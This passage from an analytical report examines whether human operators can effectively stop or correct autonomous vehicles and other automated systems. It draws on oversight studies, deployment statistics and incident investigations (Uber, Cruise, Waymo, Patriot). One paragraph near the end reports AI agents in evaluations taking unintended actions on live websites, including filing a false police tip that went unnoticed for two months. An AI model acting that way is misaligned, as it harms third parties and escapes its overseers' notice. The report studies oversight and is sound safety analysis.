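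Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, intends their safety to depend very little on remote staff. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck should stay safe even if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, which would be far too long for continuous watching but may be reasonable for answering occasional questions. A company that takes this position cannot also present remote assistance as the control that prevents collisions.

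Companies also say their vehicles will reject dangerous advice. But Markey's staff cite a federal investigation that found a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. An approval step can therefore introduce an error the vehicle might not have made alone.

Remote assistance is more useful once a vehicle has stopped. May Mobility's staff can approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behaviour, according to the company's letter to Markey. Some of Waymo's American staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward a short distance at 2 miles per hour to leave a traffic lane. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they had done so only in training. Such a command would help the cargo operator whose late stop left the vehicle across the railway siding.

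### Better interventions and happier operators

Few studies have tested whether such measures help people intervene, and one of the clearest results is discouraging. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. After a sound announced each situation, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action. An AI system greyed out options that it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. In the first nine situations, the remaining choices always included the correct action.

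Participants chose better and faster only when they had a single option left. Cutting the choices from six to two brought no significant improvement, even though it removed four wrong answers. The better results with one option mostly reflect the software's accuracy, because participants only had to click the remaining button. Faas and colleagues ask whether human oversight should be required where performance improves only once people have no meaningful choice.

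In the tenth situation, every available action led to a crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and felt that they knew less and had less influence on the outcome. The participants were not drone experts and nothing real was at stake, so trained operators might perform better. But they might perform worse on a silent failure, since no sound would alert them.

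Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method in which software gives a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one member, the system acts on it, and otherwise a person chooses. In other research, people made more accurate decisions on certain tasks when they could choose only from this set. On the cargo vehicle, if the set contained both "person" and "crate", the vehicle could slow down and prompt a person to choose. But the chosen probability holds only on average, over cases like those engineers used to set up the method, so a new uniform could weaken the guarantee.

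Much of the advice on interfaces rests on what people say they want. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with 12 people with grading experience in psychology or computer science. In groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, and later designed their ideal interface on paper.

Most participants began by regrading every answer, which left less than 15 seconds for each, and they found this inefficient and frustrating. They asked for a clearer account of their role, more insight into how the AI reached its marks, meaningful work and contact with colleagues. Their designs included confidence scores, filters for borderline cases and reminders to take breaks. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark to avoid slipping back into grading.

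This is good evidence of what can make oversight unpleasant. It also suggests that a former lorry driver in the base's control room might mentally drive one vehicle and neglect the other three. But Faas and colleagues did not measure whether the new designs helped anyone catch more errors, and grading involves no hazards that develop within seconds.

What people like can also differ from what helps them. One group gave the AI a human-like name and appearance, and another added a dancing penguin, but Faas and colleagues caution that human-like features may increase bias and over-reliance. Conversely, Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case themselves before they decide seems to reduce the influence of the AI's answer, but also makes them less accepting of the system. Preferences still matter because a bored and frustrated operator is less likely to stay attentive,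 but they are not evidence that the operator will stop the vehicle in time.

### Control in appearance only

Critics can therefore object that a team could add all these measures and still have only an appearance of control. Nagy and Miller describe a certification process in which this might happen. The Navy's rules require a detailed code inspection for safety-critical functions, and such an inspection is impractical for machine learning. But if a person is involved in a function, evaluators can rate it as less autonomous and less critical, and the inspection is no longer required. A project then benefits from adding a person whether or not that person catches any errors. Nagy and Miller's requirement that users have the knowledge to judge the algorithm is a partial safeguard, but their example does not test whether real users can judge it.

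Sterz and colleagues reply that such arrangements do not meet their conditions. They use the term "pseudo-options" for actions that only seem to influence a system, such as pressing a broken stop button, and do not count them as causal power. They urge people neither to dismiss human oversight outright nor to write it into rules before it is clear what makes it effective.

Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They offer a template for documenting who monitors what, who may intervene and how. When they applied it to hiring, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The same could happen on the base if the operator and the soldiers near an external stop button each expected the other to press it. They concede that current methods for evaluating oversight may be inadequate. They also concede that real-time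 oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents, and that designers may have to build in limits before deployment.

These replies are convincing about what should count as control, but they don't settle how much control is enough, as Sterz and colleagues say explicitly. For the cargo vehicle, the stopping test sets a minimum time, and surprise trials could show how often operators meet it. Even if operators stopped the vehicle in all 30 trials at 3 metres per second, their true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 10%. The team could then reasonably claim that the operator prevents most such collisions, but not that the operator prevents nearly all of them.

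## The view that limited deployment can earn acceptance

Thirty trials without a failure show only that operators fail less than about 10% of the time, so no practicable number of trials will show that the cargo vehicle almost never hurts anyone. Supporters of limited deployment conclude that nobody can gather all the evidence for a new system before it enters service. They would start with a few vehicles at low speed, away from the public, and add more as the fleet builds a record of safe operation.

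Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limited deployment when operator controls are missing, and also when a team cannot find design controls or established standards. It is meant to address doubt about the size of the risk, and it gives no one a new way to stop the vehicle. The team would assess whether restricted early operation could greatly increase confidence that the risk is tolerable, and whether the extra risk during that period is acceptable.

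### Why start small

Suppose the team wants at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous events per vehicle-hour, a target it derives from the risk the duty holder will accept, but the true rate is 100 times that. Four vehicles that each run 2,000 hours a year would have an 18% chance of at least one dangerous event in the first year. Twenty vehicles would have a 63% chance. Keeping the fleet small limits the harm if the safety case is wrong, although it does not make any single trip safer.

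Aviation has long relied on limited deployment to build confidence in new aircraft. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), flight tests before certification might amount to about 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 series had already flown more than 62 million. The tests cannot support a prediction over the whole life of an aircraft type, but regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from that period then supports confidence in the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

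A small start also makes sense because safety claims are sometimes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider an assessor who is 99% sure that the chance of an accident per mission is at most 10⁻⁹, but thinks it could be as high as 10⁻³ if that claim is false. The worst-case chance of an accident on the next mission is then:

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

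This is 10,000 times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Proving a figure below 10⁻⁹ would hardly change the result. Strigini (2025) suggests adding backup claims that would still hold if the main one failed. A walking-pace limit could support such a claim for the cargo vehicle, because a collision at that speed is much less likely to kill someone, even if the camera system performs far worse than it did in tests.

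### How much safe operation proves

If dangerous events happen at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. A rate above 3/n would therefore have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one event, so when none is seen, statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate.

To bring that bound down to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, the team needs 3 / (2.5 × 10⁻⁷) = 12 million hours without a dangerous event:

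| Operation without a dangerous event | Vehicle-hours | Upper bound per hour | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 vehicles for 1 year | 8,000 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,500 times higher |
| 20 vehicles for 1 year | 40,000 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 300 times higher |
| 20 vehicles for 10 years | 400,000 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 times higher |
| 20 vehicles for 300 years | 12 million | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Equal |

A single dangerous event would raise the requirement to about 19 million hours. The bound is the highest rate that the team cannot rule out from operation alone, and the true rate may be much lower.

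The same problem arises on public roads. American drivers average roughly one death per 100 million miles. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

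### What earlier evidence can add

The 3/n rule does not use anything the team knew before the vehicles started running. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the team already believes about the failure rate, and updates it as evidence arrives. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) points out that "confidence" in the RAND calculation measures how severely the test would have challenged an unreliable vehicle, while in Bayesian inference it is the probability that the failure rate is below a given limit.

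Hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only part of one, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below 10⁻³". It then calculates the result for the least favourable prior that fits this statement, so that an assessor cannot make the vehicle look safer by choosing a convenient prior.

Even strong prior evidence leaves a lot to prove. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, report that the 275 million miles would fall only to 69 million for an assessor who was already 90% confident that the cars were 100 times safer than the target. They therefore address an easier question, which is how likely the fleet is to get through a limited future period without a mishap.

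Imagine 100 fleets with equally good evidence, of which 92 have a design that can never cause a mishap and 8 have a hidden fault. The worst fault for the forecast is rare enough to escape notice at first but common enough to matter later, such as one that causes a mishap in 30% of the faulty fleets each year. After one year, the 92 sound fleets and about 5.6 of the faulty ones have had no mishap. About 4.7 of those 5.6 will have one in the next five years, which is 4.8% of the 97.6 fleets with clean records. A team that began 92% confident that its design was sound, and then had one year without a mishap, could therefore be 95% confident of five more.

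The forecast is much shorter if the team starts with less confidence or keeps adding vehicles:

| Prior confidence that the design cannot cause a mishap | 95% forecast after one clean year, constant fleet | Same forecast, fleet growing at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 72% | 6 months | 12 weeks |
| 82% | 1 year | 5 months |
| 92% | 5 years | 17 months |

A duty holder can use such a forecast to pace the expansion. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for two years and the operator then adds ten a month, which immediately drops the forecast to 10 months. If the operator instead adds three a month for the first year of expansion, the forecast never falls below 15.4 months.

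Bishop and colleagues consider the method best suited to small fleets with well-understood tasks in protected places, such as heavy trucks in an open mine. The cargo vehicle is closer to this than to a robotaxi, but nobody could credibly be 92% sure that its camera system will never cause a mishap. The team might be that sure of the laser scanner and brakes, which are simple enough to verify thoroughly. However, the scanner and brakes do not cover fog on the blind bend or fuel across the road, so the team would do well to leave the bend out of the first route.

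### Simulation and near misses

Simulated driving can raise the prior, but only as far as the team trusts the simulator. Simulation can also continue during the trial, which matters when the team claims only that the failure rate is below some small limit. The conservative forecast is then never based on a rate below that limit, however long the vehicles run safely.

Near misses provide evidence faster because they are more common than accidents. Suppose that in 40,000 hours the scanner brakes 40 times for a person the camera system has missed, or once every 1,000 hours. To meet the target for this kind of collision, the scanner may fail in no more than one in 4,000 such cases. The team could show this under the 3/n rule by running 12,000 tests with dummies and no failures, which might take months rather than centuries.

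This shortcut works only if the tests resemble the situations where the camera system fails. Bishop and colleagues warn that a monitor's effectiveness cannot be estimated separately from the vehicle it protects. For example, if heavy rain impairs both the camera and the scanner, 12,000 tests in dry weather would make the pair look much safer than it is.

The records also have to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give an invented log of 50,000 decisions by a safety monitor, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A coarser log would show only four failures. They found that the coarser data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use it conservatively. A safe outcome after braking does not show that the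 vehicle needed to brake, so sorting the failures requires someone to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

All these forecasts assume that the chance of a mishap stays the same and that future trips resemble past ones, so a summer without mishaps does not support a forecast for icy roads. The method of Bishop and colleagues also assumes that no mishap has occurred, and a single one would destroy the confidence gained so far. They consider the assumption reasonable early on, when an acceptably safe fleet should have no mishaps.

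### The record on public roads

Waymo's robotaxi service shows what a much larger staged deployment can achieve. It started in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale at first, Austin in 2024. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, they were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

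Waymo counted its crashes from mandatory federal reports, regardless of who was at fault. It compared them with police-reported crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raised the injury-crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be roughly 74%. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, and neither dataset includes much driving in snow.

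*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar result for injuries. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and excludes duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to have reported to police. The researchers found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes overall. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small.

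IIHS concludes that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that federal data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Analysts have raised another limitation, that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Waymo's remote staff advise its cars but do not brake for them, and the cars still injure people far less often than human drivers do. This is strong evidence against refusing every system that nobody can stop in time, but it does not show that another company's vehicle would be as safe on a military base.

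An average also gives little information about rare failures. Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for the result to be statistically significant. Even with no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, about the American average. A specific fault can also be hard to see in the total. If the cars failed to recognise kneeling people, and this injured someone once every 50 million miles, the fault would account for about 5 of roughly 180 injury crashes. The overall reduction would still be 82%, and investigators would probably find the pattern only by examining individual crashes.

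Waymo uses a safety case to decide beforehand whether a new software release is safe enough. It uses these crash statistics only later, to check that process.

### Who bears the early risk

Critics object that a limited deployment is an experiment on people without their consent. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish involved persons, such as maintainers, whom the organisation can train to deal with the system, from non-involved persons, such as the public and other staff. They want acceptable risk levels specified for both groups, and note that society may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system than from a traditional one.

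The base can respond by closing the first route to everyone except briefed staff. This gives people information and some protection, but their consent is weaker than it sounds, because a soldier cannot easily refuse to work beside the vehicle. With the route closed, the trial also produces little evidence about how the vehicle behaves around visitors who do not know what to expect.

Another reply is that delay also leads to deaths. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But that argument assumes the cars are already at least slightly safer, which is not yet known during an early trial. A base that replaces careful lorry drivers with an unproven vehicle may increase the risk, so it needs low speeds and few vehicles to justify the first stage.

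### Updates and new routes

Evidence gathered before a software update may not count after it. Bloomfield and colleagues say that a reliability claim must rest on tests of the same version of the software. They think carrying evidence over between versions of a machine-learning component is probably infeasible, because nobody can explain in enough detail what has changed. If the supplier retrained the camera system every month and the count of hours restarted each time, 20 vehicles would accumulate only about 3,300 hours per version. The upper bound would never fall below about 9 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 3,600 times the target.

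Bishop and colleagues reply that old evidence remains usable if the team can show convincingly that an update has not made the vehicle less safe. They also expect operators of vehicles in controlled environments to follow the traditional rule of avoiding changes to critical functions. The cargo team could freeze the software during each stage of the trial and return to a smaller fleet after every update. This would delay improvements, including fixes for faults uncovered by the trial.

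The same question arises when a vehicle moves to a new route. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which the assessor is 90% confident that a vehicle will be no less safe in its new setting, where adverse situations are rarer. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting, confidence in the safety claim was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raised it to about 89.9%, and further evidence from the old setting added almost nothing.

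Staged deployment usually moves from an easy setting to a harder one. A year of safe driving on a fenced road without pedestrians gives little reason to expect safety on a road full of them. The team would therefore have to treat each expansion as partly a new start, returning to slow speeds and few vehicles.

### Trials with a safety driver

Many trials put a person on board to take over in an emergency, so they still face the problem of intervention. Thieme and colleagues note that in the first recorded pedestrian death involving an automated car, in 2018, the design relied on a safety driver, who was looking at her phone. If a trial's safety case depends on such a driver, the team has to show that the driver can notice a pedestrian the system has missed and brake in time.

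A safety driver also makes the results harder to interpret. Bloomfield and colleagues cite simulations by Google and Waymo suggesting that about one in five manual takeovers prevented a collision. Takeovers may become rarer because the software has improved or because drivers have come to trust it, and counting them does not show which.

Supporters can answer that a trial allows supervision that would be too expensive in permanent service. For example, the base might reasonably pay for an attendant with a stop switch to walk beside each cargo vehicle for three months. At walking pace, the attendant would have a clear view and more time to react than someone watching four screens. The team could record every stop and reconstruct what the vehicle would have done without it. However, to learn how the vehicle performs unattended at its normal speed, the base would eventually have to remove the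 attendant and let the vehicle speed up, and the hours gathered at walking pace would then be much weaker evidence.

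## What incidents show about controls that existed on paper

Uber put a safety driver in each of its test cars in Arizona to prevent crashes, much as the base might send an attendant with each cargo vehicle. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of those cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Other systems have failed despite having a person who could, on paper, step in. Such cases can support either improving the operator's control or relying on something else, depending on where the intervention broke down.

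### Uber: an alert 0.2 seconds before impact

The car was travelling at 44 mph when it first detected the woman and at 39 mph when it hit her, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
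| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing her classification between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Is looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes over | Turns the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its drivers to expect them.

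Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and the driver was expected to take over, but the car did not alert her. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the car did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

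The driver was therefore Uber's main safeguard in an emergency, but the car warned her only 0.2 seconds before impact. Drivers in the pooled takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average to take over, so the alert came too late for her to act on. She could have prevented the crash only by watching the road and noticing the woman without an alert.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to react. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 74 metres from the crash site, from where the woman was in a driver's normal field of view. Investigators calculated that the car could have stopped in time if the driver had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. The stopping formula for the cargo vehicle gives about 2.6 seconds, because a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed. Either figure leaves little time, but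 the driver did not need to stop completely, because slowing down would have given the woman more time to get out of the way.

The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

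Uber could have discovered that its drivers were not always watching the road. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule against using phones. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining driver had to both watch the road and log events on a tablet.

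The company had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with these systems on, using 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The automatic brakes prevented the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a British closed-course test with a dummy and a bicycle, the car also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

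Uber counted on the driver to handle emergencies and accepted weaker automatic braking than an ordinary Volvo had. This supports the view that a machine safeguard can do the operator's job in an emergency, and it shows how a control that exists only on paper can make a system more dangerous. A base that made the same assumption about an attendant walking beside a cargo vehicle might set the vehicle's laser scanner to ignore uncertain detections.

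The NTSB's recommendations were mainly about oversight. It asked Arizona to require developers to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators before testing, and the federal car safety regulator to require and evaluate safety reports. Uber restored the second crew member and added a camera system that alerts a driver who looks away for several seconds. It also turned the Volvo's automatic emergency braking back on, removed the one-second delay before its own system braked, and resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Because Uber made these changes together, the effect of better supervision could not be separated from the rest in later results.

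### Cruise: remote staff who connected after the car had moved

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what the company knew and told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines and drew safety lessons that neither firm had been asked to address.

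| Time after impact | Car | Remote staff in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and registers a side impact | Not connected |
| 1.78 s | Stops for less than 0.1 seconds | Not connected |
| 1.83 s | Starts to pull over, dragging her | Not connected |
| Within 5 s | Is still pulling over | Connect to slightly delayed video and sound |
| 5.8 s | Detects abnormal wheel movement and begins to stop | Connected |
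| 8.8 s | Comes to rest | Connected |
| About 8 minutes | Is stationary | Emergency responders ask them to keep the car still |

Nobody was supervising the car continuously. Remote staff could help once it had connected to them, but by then it had already made the critical decision. If they connected after 5 seconds and took 3.5 seconds, as long as the cargo operator's whole chain, a stop command would have taken effect only 0.3 seconds before the car came to rest anyway, so even an expert operator with a perfect view could have done almost nothing about the dragging.

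It remains unclear what the remote staff understood at the time. According to notes from interviews Cruise conducted more than a week after the crash, one of them saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could see and hear bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two only after mass layoffs at Cruise. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. Fortune (2024) reported that the inquiry could not establish exactly what the remote team saw. The notes are good evidence that some staff knew the crash was serious, but weaker evidence that they understood the pedestrian was under the car.

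Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The car's sensors lost track of the pedestrian just before impact, so its software inferred that she was beside the car. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but it was designed to move to the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map kept it from detecting this. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would have investigated before driving on.

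Koopman argued that the car should have waited for guidance from remote staff before moving again. He also thought Cruise had removed its on-board safety drivers too early, since a person in the car could have prevented the dragging. Both points support the view that operator control can be made practicable. If the car had stayed where it first stopped, the remote staff would have had minutes instead of a few seconds to look at the cameras and call for help.

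A vehicle that stops and waits can block traffic, and Koopman suggested that criticism of stranded robotaxis for doing this may have influenced Cruise's design. Waiting would also be dangerous on the cargo vehicle's level crossing. But in most places a vehicle that may have hit a person should stay still. The command that sends the cargo vehicle to the next lay-by helps in fog, but it could cause an accident like Cruise's if an operator used it before anyone had checked under the vehicle.

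In the Cruise incident, a simple automatic check on the wheels also limited harm that the remote staff were too late to prevent. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet if it had not detected the abnormal wheel movement.

Remote staff could still have acted as a recovery control by sending an ambulance. Koopman found no indication that they or anyone else at Cruise contacted emergency services. A bystander's call alerted dispatchers about two minutes after the crash. Quinn Emanuel recommended that Cruise contact its remote staff promptly after an accident, because they are the first to see it. Most of the law firm's other recommendations concerned leadership and dealings with regulators, since safety engineering was outside its remit.

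California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, after the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles. The federal regulator, NHTSA, investigated more broadly whether the cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, and closed its investigation in January 2025 (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

A later collision in Santa Monica shows how the same kind of remote role can work. A Waymo car braked but hit a student, at a low enough speed that the student could walk to the kerb and reported only minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car stopped almost immediately in its lane. A remote agent contacted the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road.

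### Waymo's school buses: a wrong answer with time to spare

Remote staff can also fail when the vehicle waits for them. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. Texas officials reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped buses at least 19 times between the start of the school year and December 2025, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). That month Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

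On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car correctly stopped and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

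The first steps of the intervention worked. The car detected its own uncertainty, sent a question to a human agent and followed the answer. But the agent had misjudged the situation. The NTSB has not yet determined why, and the remedy depends on the cause. Waymo could improve the video if it was poor, or more staff might help if the agent was rushing through a queue of questions. Four human drivers had also passed the bus before the agent replied, which could have made it look as though cars were free to go.

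The car followed the agent's answer, so the agent was not a second check on its decision. Suppose the software recognises a stopped bus in 1,000 cases but is unsure whether its signals are on, and agents answer 1% of the questions wrongly. The cars will pass ten buses they had already stopped for. If a car could proceed only when both the agent and its own software judged the signals to be off, most of those errors would do no harm. Cars would sometimes wait a minute longer than necessary, but the protection is worth that delay.

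This case therefore counts against relying on an operator's approval just because there is time to get it. It does not show that Waymo should remove the agent and leave the decision to software, since the software had been making similar mistakes. Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the December recall had not fully fixed the problem. Investigators have since added an incident from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

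Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true; five human drivers passed the same bus in the January incident. But the comparison requires knowing how often each group makes this error, which can't be inferred from Waymo's low overall crash rate because the error has not yet caused a crash. The NTSB intends to issue recommendations when it finishes, and Koopman expected the full report to take one to two years.

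### Patriot: a veto with little to base it on

Military operators faced a harder version of the same problem in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq. US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Patriot's software followed written rules, so machine learning was not the cause. On paper, a crew member's ability to prevent a launch was a control against firing at friendly aircraft.

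The UK Ministry of Defence published its inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). As the Tornado descended towards its base in Kuwait, a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery then queried the aircraft electronically to check whether it was friendly and received no reply. The battery's crew believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

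The crew had a minute, far longer than the cargo operator gets, but little independent information to use in that time. Their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The inquiry thought that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

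The inquiry also criticised the software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles because they covered weapons from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria would have been a design control that might have kept the false alarm from reaching the crew.

An American review, the *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance* (2005), called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training to make this possible. It also called for better identification of friendly aircraft and better information sharing between air defence units. According to the review, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If a system mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise about 41 false alarms alongside nine real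 ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong about four times out of five.

The Patriot case supports making operator control practicable, provided that operators get evidence from outside the system they are checking. It gives less support to removing operators, because the software itself misidentified the aircraft. The army also could not simply order crews to wait longer, because a real missile might have killed them.

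### When nobody knows that there is something to stop

An operator who steps in only when a vehicle requests help cannot correct a mistake that the vehicle's software makes with high confidence, because the vehicle sends no request. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also describes a video of a Waymo car trying to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them.

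If the cars did not recognise the closure, the control failed because nothing prompted them to request help from Waymo's remote agents. If they did request help, either the agents' answer was wrong or the cars did not act on it correctly. Better remote staffing would help only in the second case. In the first, the cars would need to detect closures more reliably or receive notice of them from the highway authority.

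The traffic break is also a way for people outside a vehicle to control it. It depends on drivers understanding that a patrol car weaving across the lanes means "stay back", which a police officer can normally rely on. Similarly, soldiers waving at the cargo vehicle have no effect on it unless its camera system recognises the gesture. An external stop button would work without that recognition, but nobody could reach one on a car moving at freeway speed.

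California's DMV responded on 11 November by barring Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The restriction covers commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that it will last until Waymo corrects the problems. Waymo then paused freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them, including three outside California, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). It was the company's second freeway pause of the year.

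This gives some support to limited deployment, because the regulator could withdraw one type of road and leave the city service running, much as the base could close the bend and keep the rest of the route. But the restriction came six days after the construction incident, so it could not protect anyone in the work zone that day. The incident also shows that years of driving in cities had not prepared the cars for everything they would meet on a freeway.

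Software agents can leave even less for an operator to notice. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In July, one model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took two months to find and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable. The site had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm.

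Staff could presumably have halted the test at any time, but they had not noticed the action, so a faster stop button would have made no difference. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which removes the opportunity for such actions without anyone having to watch for them. However, its tests now resemble real use less closely.

### The cases that nobody investigates

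| Case | Assumed operator action | Where it broke down | Main response | View it best supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Watch the road and brake | Attention, then an alert that came too late | Driver monitoring, second crew member, automatic braking | Machine safeguards, with better supervision |
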